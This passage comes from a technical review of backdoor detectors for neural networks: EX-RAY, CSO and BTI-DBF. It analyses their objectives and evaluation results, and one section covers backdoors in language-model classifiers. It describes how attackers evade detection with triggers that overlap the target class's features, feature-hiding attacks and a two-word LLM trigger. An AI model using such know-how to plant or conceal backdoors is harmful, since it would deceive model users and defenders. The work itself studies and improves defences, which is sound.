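| ImageNet, patches (7 / 17) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

EX-RAY removed between 78% and 100% of the false alarms. Liu and colleagues call the accompanying increase in missed backdoors small, which seems generous. Among the round 2 networks with polygon triggers, missed backdoors rose from 22 to 78, more than a quarter of the backdoored networks in that group. Accuracy on the group still rose from 71.0% to 88.3%, partly because it had two clean networks for every backdoored one. With equal numbers of each, the same error rates would still improve accuracy, from about 76% to about 84%, but a defender who fears a missed backdoor more than a false alarm might not want to use EX-RAY.

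Simpler comparisons worked less well. In two example networks, images with the planted trigger had features closer to the target class than images with the natural one, with average distances of 0.59 and 0.74, the opposite of what one would expect. Limiting the comparison to the neurons that a technique called DeepLIFT rated most important for recognising a class gave nearly equal distances, 0.22 for the planted trigger and 0.21 for the natural one. Many of those neurons may matter for a similar class too. On the round 2 polygon networks, a filter based on DeepLIFT left only 11 false alarms but kept 152 of the real detections, while EX-RAY kept 198.

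Liu and colleagues had chosen the limits on trigger size using these networks, so the competition's hidden test sets are a fairer check. They measured AUC on those sets, which is the probability that a random backdoored network gets a higher score than a random clean one. Adding EX-RAY to ABS raised the AUC from 0.736 to 0.892 in round 2 and from 0.549 to 0.902 in round 4. The combination ranked first in both rounds and second in round 3.

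EX-RAY also reduced Neural Cleanse's false alarms on the 552 clean networks in round 2 from 332 to 73, but detections fell from 180 to 127. It can only cancel alarms, so it can't detect a backdoor that the inversion method missed.

EX-RAY can help indirectly, by letting the defender search for larger triggers. The planted polygons in round 2 covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When ABS allowed patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it raised false alarms on more than 400 of the 552 clean networks, so this setting is useless without a filter. The conference version uses EX-RAY with larger size limits to detect attacks with large triggers. In a composite attack, for example, the trigger is an ordinary object, so a butterfly in a picture of a cat makes the network answer "bird". Liu and colleagues tested 20 clean and 20 backdoored networks on each of five datasets. Even with the best size limit, ABS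 alone was 58% to 70% accurate, compared with 83% to 88% with EX-RAY. For triggers that imitate a reflection in a window, EX-RAY raised accuracy from 55–68% to 80–85%.

Planted and natural triggers also respond differently to repair. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 networks on images that carried the reconstructed trigger and their correct labels. After fine-tuning, the size of the smallest trigger that still worked rose from 19 to 97 for the planted triggers but only from 25.8 to 60.2 for the natural ones. Repairing the natural ones also reduced accuracy more (by 2.8 points against 1.0). The experiment is small, but it fits the idea that a network can unlearn a planted trigger, such as a white square, more easily than a feature it uses to recognise the class, such as a bird's beak.

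### When a planted trigger resembles the target class

EX-RAY assumes that a planted trigger uses different features from the target class. Liu and colleagues show a case where this happened to be false. The signs of the source and target classes differed mainly in border colour, one red and the other white, and the attacker's trigger was a red polygon. The trigger's features overlapped with those that distinguish the two classes, so EX-RAY classified the backdoored network as clean.

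The opposite mistake happens when two classes are almost identical. Nearly any small perturbation can then move an image from one class to the other, including perturbations that resemble neither. EX-RAY measures little overlap and flags the perturbation as a planted trigger. It therefore handles natural features better than universal adversarial perturbations, which inversion also returns.

An attacker can deliberately make a trigger overlap with the target class's own features. For the conference version, Liu and colleagues cut triggers of four sizes out of a dog picture and used them to plant backdoors with "dog" as the target label, in ten CIFAR-10 networks per size.

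| Trigger size (pixels) | 80 | 120 | 160 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on clean networks | 39% | 56% | 63% | 70% |
| Backdoored networks detected | 100% | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The false-alarm rate stayed at 10%. Liu and colleagues argue that the largest trigger hardly counts as an attack, since it is almost the same as pasting in a dog and already works on 70% of images in clean networks. That is a reasonable way to judge how much the attacker gained, but EX-RAY was still wrong half the time about whether a supplier had tampered with the network.

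More directly, an attacker can train the network so that triggered images produce nearly the same activations as clean images of the target class. When Liu and colleagues did this strongly enough, EX-RAY's false-alarm rate rose to 65%. The clean networks had not changed, so the decision threshold presumably had to move to keep catching the backdoored one. The attack also reduced the network's accuracy on clean images from 89% to 82%, which a buyer might notice.

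### Suppressing the class's features during the search

EX-RAY depends on the inversion method to find the right candidate. If inversion for the true target class returns a natural feature, EX-RAY will correctly classify that feature as natural but wrongly classify the network as clean. CSO changes the search to make it less likely to return a natural feature.

Yang, Miller and Kesidis introduced CSO in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. The method builds on their point that a trigger adds only to the target class's score. In an invented example, a clean class with strong features scores 9, and the target class scores 10, with 4 points from its own features and 6 from the trigger. An outlier test can't separate scores this close. If the detector suppresses each class's own features so that they contribute only 1 point, the clean class scores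 1 and the target class scores 7.

The argument is exact for a simple linear classifier, where each class $k$ has a weight vector $w_k$ and an input $y$ gets the score $w_k^\top y$. Yang and colleagues assume that $w_k$ is a weighted sum of the class's training images, as in a support vector machine. For the target class, the sum also includes a poisoned image $b$ with weight $\alpha$. A detector that searches for the highest-scoring input of length 1 finds the score $\|w_k\|$, which can be large for any class. If the detector may only use inputs perpendicular to all of the class's clean training images, the score for a clean class is exactly 0, because $w_k$ is a weighted sum of those images. For the target class, the highest score is $\|b_\perp\|$, where $b_\perp$ is the part of $\alpha b$ perpendicular to the clean images, and this is greater than 0.

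The proof holds only if the poisoned image is not a combination of the target class's clean images. With more training images than features, a class's images will usually span the whole space, leaving no perpendicular direction. The proof is therefore better read as a motivation than as a guarantee. For real networks, CSO uses a few images per class and replaces the strict constraint with a penalty.

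### The penalty and the detectors it joins

CSO first finds the features that belong to each class. Using a small set $D_k$ of clean images from class $k$, it learns a feature mask $v_k$ by solving

$$\min_{v_k}\sum_{x\in D_k}\Big[L\big(S_b(v_k\odot S_a(x)),\,k\big)-L\big(S_b((1-v_k)\odot S_a(x)),\,k\big)\Big]$$

Here $S_a$ is the feature extractor and $S_b$ the classifier head. The first loss is small when the head can recognise the class from the features that the mask keeps. The second enters with a minus sign, so the mask also has to leave out features from which the head could recognise the class. (BTI-DBF learns one such mask for all classes together, and so needs no scan of classes.)

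CSO then compares a candidate input $z$, such as a clean image with a candidate trigger, with the masked features of the target class's clean images:

$$C_t(z)=\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t}\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{\langle S_a(z),\;v_t\odot S_a(x)\rangle}{\|S_a(z)\|\;\|v_t\odot S_a(x)\|}\right)$$

The fraction is a cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. ReLU replaces negative values with 0. Without it, the search could lower the penalty by pushing the features away from the target class, which would give the defender no information about a trigger. In a test on BadNets backdoors, removing ReLU cut the detection rate from 96% to 70%.

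The detector adds $\lambda C_t(z)$ to whatever it already minimises, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Yang and colleagues did this for four detectors:

- Neural Cleanse.
- PT-RED, which looks for the smallest perturbation that moves images from one class to another when added to their pixels.
- MMBD, which looks for the input with the largest margin, meaning the gap between one class's score and the next highest. It needs no clean images, and it relies on networks becoming unusually confident about a backdoor's target class.
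- MLBD, a variant of MMBD that uses the class's score alone.

Neural Cleanse with CSO therefore uses two masks, its own pixel mask for the trigger and the feature mask $v_t$ for the target class.

### What the penalty changes

Yang and colleagues made the tests deliberately hard. For each attack, they chose about the lowest poisoning rate that still gave a high attack success rate. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, this was 0.1%, or 50 of 50,000 training images. They trained ten networks per attack and ran each detector five times on each network. A detection counted only if it named the correct target label. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 for five all-to-one attacks. The first column is the share of clean networks that the detector passed.

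| Correct results (%) | Clean | BadNets | WaNet | IAD | Label-consistent | BppAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72 | 90 | 26 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| with CSO | 70 | 100 | 54 | 74 | 4 | 18 |
| PT-RED | 62 | 0 | 46 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| with CSO | 72 | 54 | 62 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| MMBD | 86 | 82 | 90 | 76 | 30 | 0 |
| with CSO | 96 | 92 | 88 | 84 | 76 | 36 |

CSO helped most where the original detector was weak, and the 2-point loss on WaNet is too small to mean much with ten networks. Some of the figures are low because few training images were poisoned. When 10% of the training images were poisoned, MMBD with CSO found 96% of WaNet and IAD backdoors, all of the label-consistent ones and 88% of the BppAttack ones.

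The effect on false alarms is less consistent. With CSO, MMBD's false alarm rate fell from 14% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 24% to 14% on traffic signs. But Neural Cleanse raised about as many false alarms on CIFAR-10 with CSO as without it. On a 40-class subset of TinyImageNet, a set of small ImageNet photographs, Neural Cleanse raised false alarms in 90% of trials without CSO and 72% with it. So removing class features doesn't fix a detector whose score varies for other reasons, such as having only ten clean images per class when searching for a small patch.

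CSO has to suppress the features of a single class. When Yang and colleagues gave MMBD one mask for all ten classes, it found 88% of the BadNets backdoors that moved one source class to one target class, compared with 96% with separate masks. The gap was much larger for a "mixed-label" attack, in which the attacker also adds the trigger to images of other classes but keeps their correct labels, so that the network learns to react to the trigger only on images of the source class. One mask for all classes found 36% of these backdoors, and separate masks found 70%. Detection was worse when the attacker used more of the correctly labelled images with the trigger, and with three for each mislabelled one, even separate masks found only 46%.

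### Overlap under the penalty

CSO penalises any part of a trigger that resembles the target class, so overlap between the two should weaken the signal CSO is meant to keep. Yang and colleagues measured this overlap as the average cosine similarity, in the last convolutional layer, between triggered images and clean images of the target class. The second row of the table gives the same measure for clean images of other classes, and the third compares the target class's clean images with one another.

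| Similarity to the target class | BadNets | WaNet | IAD | Label-consistent | BppAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered images | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Other classes, no trigger | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Target class | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

CSO needs a trigger that doesn't bring images any closer to the target class's features. This holds for BadNets, WaNet and the label-consistent attack, but the IAD and BppAttack triggers more than double the similarity. Consistent with this, MMBD with CSO detected BppAttack least often, at 36%. IAD fits less well, since the method found 84% of its backdoors despite a similar overlap.

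Yang and colleagues then tried to defeat CSO by using the target class's own features as the trigger. With "dog" as the target, they blended random 8×8-pixel crops of a dog's face into the poisoned images. At the strongest blend, triggered images were almost as similar to the target class as dogs were to one another (0.64 against 0.67). MMBD with CSO still detected the backdoor in 90% of trials at that blend, and in all trials at blends up to 0.5. This is surprising, and the most likely explanation is that the penalty is too soft to remove an overlapping trigger completely. Poisoning may make the network so sensitive to the dog's face that the gain in margin outweighs the penalty. If so, CSO withstands this attack because it suppresses class features imperfectly, which is a less reassuring reason than the one in the linear proof.

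It did worse when the attacker controlled training and hid the backdoor inside the network. The Bypassing attack trains the network to make the internal features of triggered and clean images indistinguishable. MMBD detected none of these backdoors, and MMBD with CSO detected 40% of them. Other attacks of this kind go further in making a backdoor's features resemble benign ones.

### The same idea in language models

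In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the penalty to language models used as classifiers, such as a model that answers "positive" or "negative" about a film review. Here a natural feature is a word. In a model with a backdoor triggered by the phrase "Tell me seriously", they ranked about 30,000 single tokens by how strongly each pushed negative reviews towards "positive". Words like "Effective" topped the list, and "seriously" came 830th. Their penalty compares the change a candidate makes to the model's internal features with the change from a negative review to a positive one. With the penalty, "seriously" rose to second place and "Effective" fell from first to 2,354th.

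On a seven-topic classification task with Qwen3-4B, the version that searches over actual words detected nine or ten of every ten backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of ten clean ones. Without the penalty, the same search detected no backdoored models and flagged all ten clean ones. The search was slow, taking about 23 hours for a much smaller model, and it only handles models that choose from a fixed list of one-token answers.

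Overlap defeats this version more clearly than it defeats the one for images. The word search found the backdoor in all ten models when Li and colleagues used "magnificent" as the trigger for "positive", but in none when they used "fabulous magnificent". They point out that this attack is easy to notice in other ways. A typical positive word that the attacker never used as a trigger now flipped 42% of negative reviews, and a filter for out-of-place words removed both trigger words from the input. Both checks happen outside the inversion, though, and the filter works only once someone has sent the model a triggered review.

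## Learning which features benign images use

EX-RAY and CSO identify what distinguishes one class from others, so the defender has to repeat the work for every class or pair of classes. BTI-DBF makes a single, coarser split for all classes at once. It separates the features that clean images need for correct classification from the rest of the network's features, then looks for the trigger among the remaining ones. Xu, Huang and colleagues start with the benign features because clean images, which the defender has, show them directly, so the defender can search without guessing the trigger or its target label.

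### The mask objective

BTI-DBF uses the familiar cut $f(x)=S_b(S_a(x))$. In ResNet-18, the 18-layer network in most of these experiments, the feature extractor $S_a$ turns a CIFAR-10 image into 512 maps of 4×4 values, or 8,192 features. The feature mask $m$ has one entry between 0 and 1 for each of them, and BTI-DBF finds it by solving

$$\min_{m}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[L\big(S_b(S_a(x)\odot m),\,y\big)-L\big(S_b(S_a(x)\odot(1-m)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

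This has the same form as CSO's objective for a single class, except that the sum runs over $D$, the defender's clean images $x$ of all classes with their correct labels $y$. The first cross-entropy loss, computed on the features the mask keeps, is the kept-feature loss. The second, computed on the features it leaves out, is the remaining-feature loss. A mask entry close to 1 means that the feature is probably benign.

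With one search instead of ten, the whole inversion took about 60 seconds on CIFAR-10. That is less than a third of the time taken by the fastest alternative that Xu, Huang and colleagues tried, and less than a twentieth of the time UNICORN took. The search also determines what share of the features is benign, so the defender doesn't have to choose it in advance.

Some reviewers doubted that benign and backdoor features can be separated at all. *Author Response (Reviewer pvdL)*, written by the BTI-DBF team during peer review, claims that the method's soft mask can separate them even where neurons respond to both. A mask of zeros and ones has to assign each feature wholly to one side, while a soft mask can divide it, for example with an entry of 0.6. This helps less than it seems to, because the mask multiplies a feature by the same number for every image, so each side gets a scaled copy of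 the same signal. If a feature rises for birds and also for the trigger, 60% of it still rises for both. *BAN*, which presents a detector that also uses a feature mask, concedes that a fixed mask doesn't always match the division between benign and backdoor features.

### Settings that matter

The search starts with every entry at 0, so at first all features count as remaining. It runs for 20 iterations with a step size of 0.01, using 5% of the clean training images. The run commands that Xu, Huang and colleagues published with their code also set 20 rounds, with 128 images per batch.

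The algorithm printed in the paper updates the mask by plain gradient descent, $m \leftarrow m-0.01\,\nabla_m \ell$, where $\ell$ is the objective. The definition of $m$ requires entries between 0 and 1, but the algorithm doesn't enforce this. If every entry rose to 2, the remaining features would be multiplied by $1-2=-1$, which turns all the evidence for the correct label into evidence against it. Raising the entries further would make the remaining-feature loss grow without limit, so the objective would have no minimum. A working version therefore has to clip the mask, as Xu, Liu and colleagues do in theirs.

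The optimiser matters too. A plain gradient step is proportional to the gradient, which is tiny for each feature because the evidence is spread across 8,192 of them. Twenty epochs on 2,500 images in batches of 128 give 400 steps, and 400 plain steps would probably leave the mask almost empty. Adam, a common optimiser, rescales the step for each mask entry and can move it by about 0.01 per step however small its gradient, so 400 steps are enough to take an entry from 0 to 1. *BAN* trains its mask using Adam with a learning rate of 0.01 for 20 epochs.

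The defender must also choose the layer at which to cut the network. Xu, Huang and colleagues compared the 11th, 13th, 15th and 17th layers of ResNet-18, where the 17th is the last convolutional layer. The choice hardly mattered for BadNets and Blended, which had a DSR of at least 90% at every layer tested. For WaNet, DSR rose from 20% at the 11th layer to 62% at the 13th and 100% at the 15th. For IAD, it was 32%, 8% and 16% at the three earlier layers and 100% at the last. They suggest that a network needs more layers to memorise complicated triggers, which fits these figures, though BppAttack's DSR fluctuates (26%, 78%, 44% and 98%).

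### Why the mask fills with ones

Xu, Liu and colleagues noticed that nothing in the objective limits the size of the mask, and that the easiest way to lower the objective is to keep everything.

If every entry of $m$ is 1, all features are kept, so the kept-feature loss is the network's ordinary loss on clean images, which is close to 0. The remaining features are all 0. In ResNet-18, the head averages each feature map and applies one fully connected layer, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of the averages plus a constant. When the features are 0, each score is just its constant, which is the same for every image. If the constants are roughly equal, each of ten classes gets a probability of about 1/10, and the loss is about $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. Unequal constants can't lower the loss when the defender has equally many images of each class, because no fixed set of ten probabilities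 has an average loss below $\ln 10$ on those images.

A clean network and a backdoored one therefore give almost the same value. If the ordinary loss is 0.10, the objective is $0.10-2.30=-2.20$ for a full mask. The search starts from an empty mask, where the objective is $+2.20$ because replacing $m$ with $1-m$ swaps the two losses. So filling the mask lowers the objective by 4.4 without locating any backdoor.

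Another mask can only do much better than the full one if the remaining-feature loss rises above 2.30. Features that carry no information about the label aren't enough for this; they have to push clean images towards wrong labels. Suppose the mask is full and the search moves a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of feature $i$ to the remaining side. If the network is already confident and correct on clean images, the objective changes by about

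$$\varepsilon\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[a_i(x)\,(w_{y,i}-\bar w_i)\big]$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the value of the feature, $w_{y,i}$ is the head's weight from it to the correct class, and $\bar w_i$ is its average weight over all classes. For a feature that mostly supports correct labels, this is positive, so moving it makes the objective worse and the mask keeps it. Most features of a well-trained network should be of this kind.

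A backdoor feature that is completely silent without the trigger has $a_i(x)=0$ for every clean image. The change is then exactly 0, so the objective does not depend on the feature's mask entry, which stays at its starting value. Starting at $m=0$ therefore leaves the feature among the remaining ones, where the defender wants it, while starting at $m=1$ would count it as benign. Real backdoor features are rarely this silent, though. When Gu and colleagues amplified the trigger neurons in their traffic-sign network, accuracy on clean signs fell too.

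CSO has no size penalty either, but its separate masks for each class should be less likely to fill. For example, a feature typical of trucks may fire faintly on a cat and push it away from "cat". Leaving this feature out lowers the objective in a search that uses only cats, but a search over all classes keeps it because it helps classify trucks.

### A penalty on the mask's size

To stop the mask from filling, Xu, Liu and colleagues added its size to the objective:

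$$\min_{m}\; L\big(S_b(S_a(x)\odot m),\,y\big)-L\big(S_b(S_a(x)\odot(1-m)),\,y\big)+\lambda\,|m|$$

Here $|m|$ is the sum of the mask's entries, as in Neural Cleanse, but over features instead of pixels. They call the version of BTI-DBF with this first step BTI-DBF\*. They measured the mask's size and both losses on one backdoored CIFAR-10 network per attack, with and without the penalty. A full mask would have size 8,192.

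| Attack | Mask size, no penalty | Kept loss | Remaining loss | Mask size, penalty | Kept loss | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 8,054 | 0.14 | 2.17 | 2,259 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Blended | 8,118 | 0.04 | 2.22 | 2,085 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| WaNet | 7,703 | 0.05 | 2.39 | 7,401 | 0.06 | 2.34 |
| IAD | 7,895 | 0.03 | 2.25 | 7,899 | 0.03 | 2.25 |
| BppAttack | 7,260 | 0.09 | 2.78 | 7,148 | 0.09 | 2.80 |

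Without the penalty, the masks are between 89% and 99% full. On the BadNets network, the mask leaves out less than 2% of the total weight, so the head receives almost no input from the remaining features. These features give a loss of 2.17, but this isn't evidence that they mislead the network, because almost no input gives a loss close to 2.30. Xu, Liu and colleagues interpret the result the same way.

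With the penalty, the BadNets mask shrinks to just over a quarter of full size, and the remaining-feature loss falls to 0.26. They conclude that BadNets' backdoor features are less prominent than BppAttack's and harder to separate. The losses also support an inference they don't draw, that the penalised mask has split the benign features into two groups, each good enough to classify with, instead of separating them from the backdoor features. A loss of 0.26 corresponds to a probability of roughly 77% for the correct label, so the head still recognises clean images from the remaining features, nearly as well as from the kept ones, whose loss is 0.21. This is possible because a large network has many redundant features, and the penalty favours keeping only as many as classification requires. The same happens with the Blended network.

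BppAttack looks different. Its mask barely changes with the penalty, and its remaining-feature loss of 2.80 is clearly above 2.30, so the features left out mislead the head on clean images. A head that gave one label a probability of 58% and the other nine just under 5% each on every image would have the same loss. Features that push every image towards the target label would behave this way, although the loss alone isn't enough to tell whether they favour the attacker's label.

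For WaNet and IAD, the remaining-feature losses are so close to 2.30 that the features left out may be either backdoor features that stay inactive on clean images or a few unimportant leftovers. In an experiment on a small fully connected network, Xu, Liu and colleagues found losses near 2.30 both with and without a backdoor. With the penalised objective, the remaining-feature loss was 2.29 when the network was clean and 2.34 when it had a BadNets backdoor.

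The strength of the backdoor seems to determine whether the mask can isolate it. The *BAN* paper reports the losses for BadNets networks trained with different shares of poisoned images.

| Poisoned share of training images | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 98.7% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Benign accuracy | 93.5% | 93.4% | 91.0% | 89.3% | 86.1% | 77.8% |
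| Remaining-feature loss | 0.17 | 0.35 | 2.06 | 2.43 | 3.13 | 4.27 |

The trigger works almost perfectly at every poisoning rate, but the loss rises clearly above 2.30 only from 20% onwards, by which point the backdoor has lowered benign accuracy by about 4 points. An attacker has little reason to poison that much. At the more realistic rates of 1% and 5%, the remaining features classify clean images well, so the mask hasn't isolated the backdoor.

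### How large the penalty should be

The result depends heavily on $\lambda$. Xu, Liu and colleagues tried ten values on an example CIFAR-10 network, and five of them show the pattern.

| $\lambda$ | Mask size | Kept-feature loss | Remaining-feature loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,189 | 0.27 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 8,131 | 0.27 | 2.29 |
| 0.7 | 7,898 | 0.26 | 2.24 |
| 0.8 | 597 | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 2.33 | 0.28 |

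Up to 0.7, the mask keeps nearly everything. At 0.8, it keeps 7% of the total weight, and the remaining features classify clean images better than the kept ones do. At 0.9, the kept features are useless and the remaining ones do all the classification, the reverse of what the objective is meant to achieve. None of the ten values gave both a low kept-feature loss and a remaining-feature loss above 2.30. The team looked at mask sizes and chose 0.75, between the two extremes. This method requires no knowledge of the backdoor, but because the mask shrinks so sharply between 0.7 and 0.8, the same value can leave it nearly full on one network and nearly empty on another.

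The value may not carry over to other code either. If the penalty were the raw sum of the mask's entries, even $\lambda=0.1$ would add about 819 to the objective for a full mask, against losses of two or three, and the search would empty the mask immediately. The mask stayed full at that setting, so the code behind these figures must scale the penalty down by some factor that the formula omits. The pruning defence in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) includes such a factor in its formula, dividing the penalty by the number of entries. It learns a mask over the network's components from clean data, so that the selected components classify clean images correctly and the others misclassify them.

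The penalty needed to outweigh the gain from a full mask also grows with the number of classes. With $K$ classes, a full mask raises the remaining-feature loss to about $\ln K$, which is 3.76 for 43 traffic signs and 5.30 for 200 ImageNet classes.

### The detection rerun

Xu, Liu and colleagues then tested whether the change helps detect backdoors. They trained 20 backdoored ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for each attack and 20 clean ones, and counted how many each method flagged as backdoored.

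| Networks flagged, out of 20 | Clean | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | IAD | BppAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTI-DBF | 0 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 19 | 20 |
| BTI-DBF\* | 0 | 18 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 20 |

The penalty raised detection from 25% to 90% for BadNets, from 0% to 100% for Blended and from 35% to 90% for WaNet. It made little difference for IAD and BppAttack, which the original method already detected.

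The collapse of the mask is a good explanation for Blended and BadNets, whose unpenalised masks were the fullest in the earlier measurements. After learning the mask, BTI-DBF trains a generator to change an image's remaining features while preserving its benign ones, and a nearly full mask leaves almost nothing to change. The explanation fits WaNet less well, because the penalty shrank its mask only slightly (from 7,703 to 7,401), yet detection more than doubled. The masks come from a single network per attack, and the other WaNet networks may have behaved differently.

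The better detection doesn't show that the penalised mask finds the benign features, because on the BadNets network the remaining features could still classify clean images. The penalty may help just by leaving the generator more features to change, including those the trigger uses.

### Flagging a network and naming its target

The BTI-DBF paper reports a DSR of 100% for BadNets, Blended and WaNet, but DSR is a different measure from the one that gave 25%, 0% and 35%. Xu, Huang and colleagues trained ten backdoored networks per attack, with different target labels, and ran the inversion five times on each. They fed the generated images to the network, took the most frequent predicted label as the method's answer, and counted a success if it was the true target. There is always a most frequent label, so DSR doesn't test whether the method can tell if a network has a backdoor.

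In the rerun, the method had to make that decision, which requires a threshold. Suppose the network gives the target label to 30% of the generated images and each of the other nine labels to about 8%. This counts as a success for DSR, but a detector that flags a network only when most images share a label would classify this one as clean. The rerun also used different networks, with 3×3-pixel patches for BadNets and a blend of 0.2 for Blended, whereas Xu, Huang and colleagues used 2×2 pixels and 0.1.

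However, different measures probably don't explain the whole gap. If the mask had filled completely in the original experiments, the best generator would have returned every image unchanged, and the most frequent label would have been up to chance. A DSR of 98% to 100% on all six attacks rules this out. The mask started at 0 and the search was short, so the original search may have stopped before the mask was full. In that case, the small number of steps kept the mask from filling, as the penalty does in BTI-DBF\*, and a small change in the code could determine whether the mask collapses.

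Xu, Huang and colleagues also ran the inversion with the mask fixed at 0, so that the generator could change any feature.

| DSR (%) | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | IAD | Label-consistent | BppAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask fixed at 0 | 68 | 42 | 24 | 22 | 58 | 44 |
| Learned mask | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

On their networks, the learned mask worked far better than no mask, which is the best evidence that it captures something real about the benign features. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from choosing the right features and how much from limiting the generator to fewer features. Testing a random mask of the same size would have helped separate the two effects.

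### Other networks and larger datasets

The gains from the penalty are smaller and less consistent on larger images, where *BAN* tested ten networks per case. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, BTI-DBF flagged four WaNet networks and BTI-DBF\* flagged six, but for IAD the number fell from nine to eight. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the penalty raised the number of WaNet networks detected from six to nine, and both versions detected all ten IAD networks. On the same subset, BTI-DBF also flagged three of the ten clean networks, while BTI-DBF\* flagged none.

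On CIFAR-10, BTI-DBF\*'s false alarms varied with architecture. It flagged none of 20 clean ResNet-18 networks, 3 of 20 clean DenseNet121 networks and 6 of 20 clean VGG16 networks. Neural Cleanse flagged no clean networks of any of the three architectures, but it also missed every IAD backdoor.

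## Generating triggers from the remaining features

Once BTI-DBF has its feature mask, it searches for a change to images that moves the remaining features as far as possible and the benign features as little as possible. If the mask is right, the attacker's trigger has this effect, while a natural feature of a class does not.

### The generator objective

BTI-DBF uses a generator, a second neural network $G_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ that takes an image and returns an altered copy. Xu, Huang and colleagues use a U-Net, which compresses the image step by step and then expands it back to full size, with shortcut connections that carry over fine detail. The trigger for an image $x$ is the difference $G_\theta(x)-x$.

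Wang and colleagues point out in *UNICORN* that most inversion methods assume the trigger is one static pattern in the pixels. A generator can instead change each image differently.

To train the generator, BTI-DBF solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_{x\in D}\Big(\|\Delta_x\odot m\|-\|\Delta_x\odot(1-m)\|\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x-G_\theta(x)\|\le\tau$$

where $\Delta_x=S_a(x)-S_a(G_\theta(x))$ is the difference between the features of the original image and those of the altered one. The term with $m$ measures how far the benign features move. The term with $1-m$ measures how far the remaining features move, and its minus sign rewards that movement. The number $\tau$ limits the change to the image. The suspect network and the mask stay fixed throughout.

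The objective contains neither a label nor the classifier head, so the generator doesn't aim at any class. The defender finds the target label afterwards by running the altered images through the network and counting the predicted classes. Only the mask steers the generator towards the backdoor, since moving any remaining feature in any direction counts equally. One reviewer suspected that the search directions would be fairly random because the benign features of a single class can form many clusters. In reply, *Author Response (Reviewer pvdL)* states that the method assumes only that the mask can separate backdoor features from benign ones. The method therefore depends heavily on the mask.

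### An example with three features

Suppose the feature extractor returns three values. The first two are benign and the third responds to the trigger, so the correct mask is $m=(1,1,0)$. A clean image has the features $(2,1,0)$.

An adversarial change to the image might produce the features $(1,3,0)$. This changes the first two features, which the mask keeps, by $-1$ and $2$, so the objective is $\sqrt{1+4}=2.24$. A trigger that produces $(2,1,4)$ changes only the remaining feature, so the objective is $0-4=-4$. The generator minimizes the objective, which is 0 for an unchanged image, so it learns to add the trigger and avoid the adversarial change.

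| Mask | Adversarial change, to (1,3,0) | Backdoor change, to (2,1,4) | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0) | 2.24 | −4 | 0 |
| (0,0,0) | −2.24 | −4 | 0 |
| (1,1,1) | 2.24 | 4 | 0 |

With an empty mask, the objective rewards both the trigger and the adversarial change, and a stronger adversarial change can score better than the trigger. For example, features of $(1,6,0)$ would give an objective of $-5.10$. With a full mask, every change makes the objective worse, so the best generator returns each image unchanged, which is why mask collapse matters.

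In practice, masks contain fractional values. The squares of the two norms differ by $\sum_i\Delta_i^2(2m_i-1)$, so the generator is penalized for moving a feature whose mask entry is above 0.5 and rewarded for moving one whose entry is below 0.5.

A real trigger may also weaken the benign features. If triggered images had the features $(1,1,4)$, the objective would be $1-4=-3$, which is worse than the $-4$ for $(2,1,4)$. Even a perfect search would then return a trigger slightly different from the attacker's, because the objective is lower for triggers that leave the benign features unchanged.

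### How much the generator may change an image

BTI-DBF enforces the limit by switching between two losses. While the altered images are within $\tau$ of the originals, the training step optimizes only the feature objective. Once they are further away, it minimizes only the distance between the images. Moving the remaining features further always lowers the feature objective, so the generator probably ends up using most of the allowed distance, however small the real trigger is.

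Xu, Huang and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.3 and give the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes, as an example of the distance. This can't be right if they mean the plain norm over the whole image. A 2×2 patch changes 12 values, three colour values for each of four pixels. On a scale from 0 to 1, each value can change by up to 1, so the norm can reach $\sqrt{12}=3.46$, more than ten times the limit. A patch within the limit could change all 12 values by only 0.087 each, or 22 of 255 brightness levels.

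The paper doesn't define the distance more precisely. The run commands that Xu, Huang and colleagues published with their code set "norm_bound" to 0.3, without units. They told reviewers that a small limit is realistic even for visible triggers such as BadNets, because these triggers change only a few pixels. That argument makes sense if the distance is an average over the image, since the unchanged pixels would lower the average.

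| Largest possible distance for a patch | 2×2 on CIFAR-10 | 32×32 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Root of the summed squares | 3.46 | 55.4 |
| Root of the mean square | 0.063 | 0.143 |
| Mean square | 0.004 | 0.020 |

Two other facts suggest that $\tau$ limits an average change rather than a total. The paper lists one value of $\tau$ for all its experiments, including those on ImageNet, where the BadNets patch measures 32×32 pixels and BTI-DBF still identified the correct target label in 98% of trials. The paper also repeats its removal experiments with the ℓ1 norm, which adds up absolute changes, and leaves the other settings unchanged. The defences still worked, which would be surprising if the changes to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image had to add up to 0.3 or less.

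If the distance is an average, the limit does little to keep the generated trigger close to the real one. A root mean square of 0.3 would let the generator change every colour value by almost a third of its range, and the total change could be nearly five times as large as that of a 2×2 patch.

### Measuring the result

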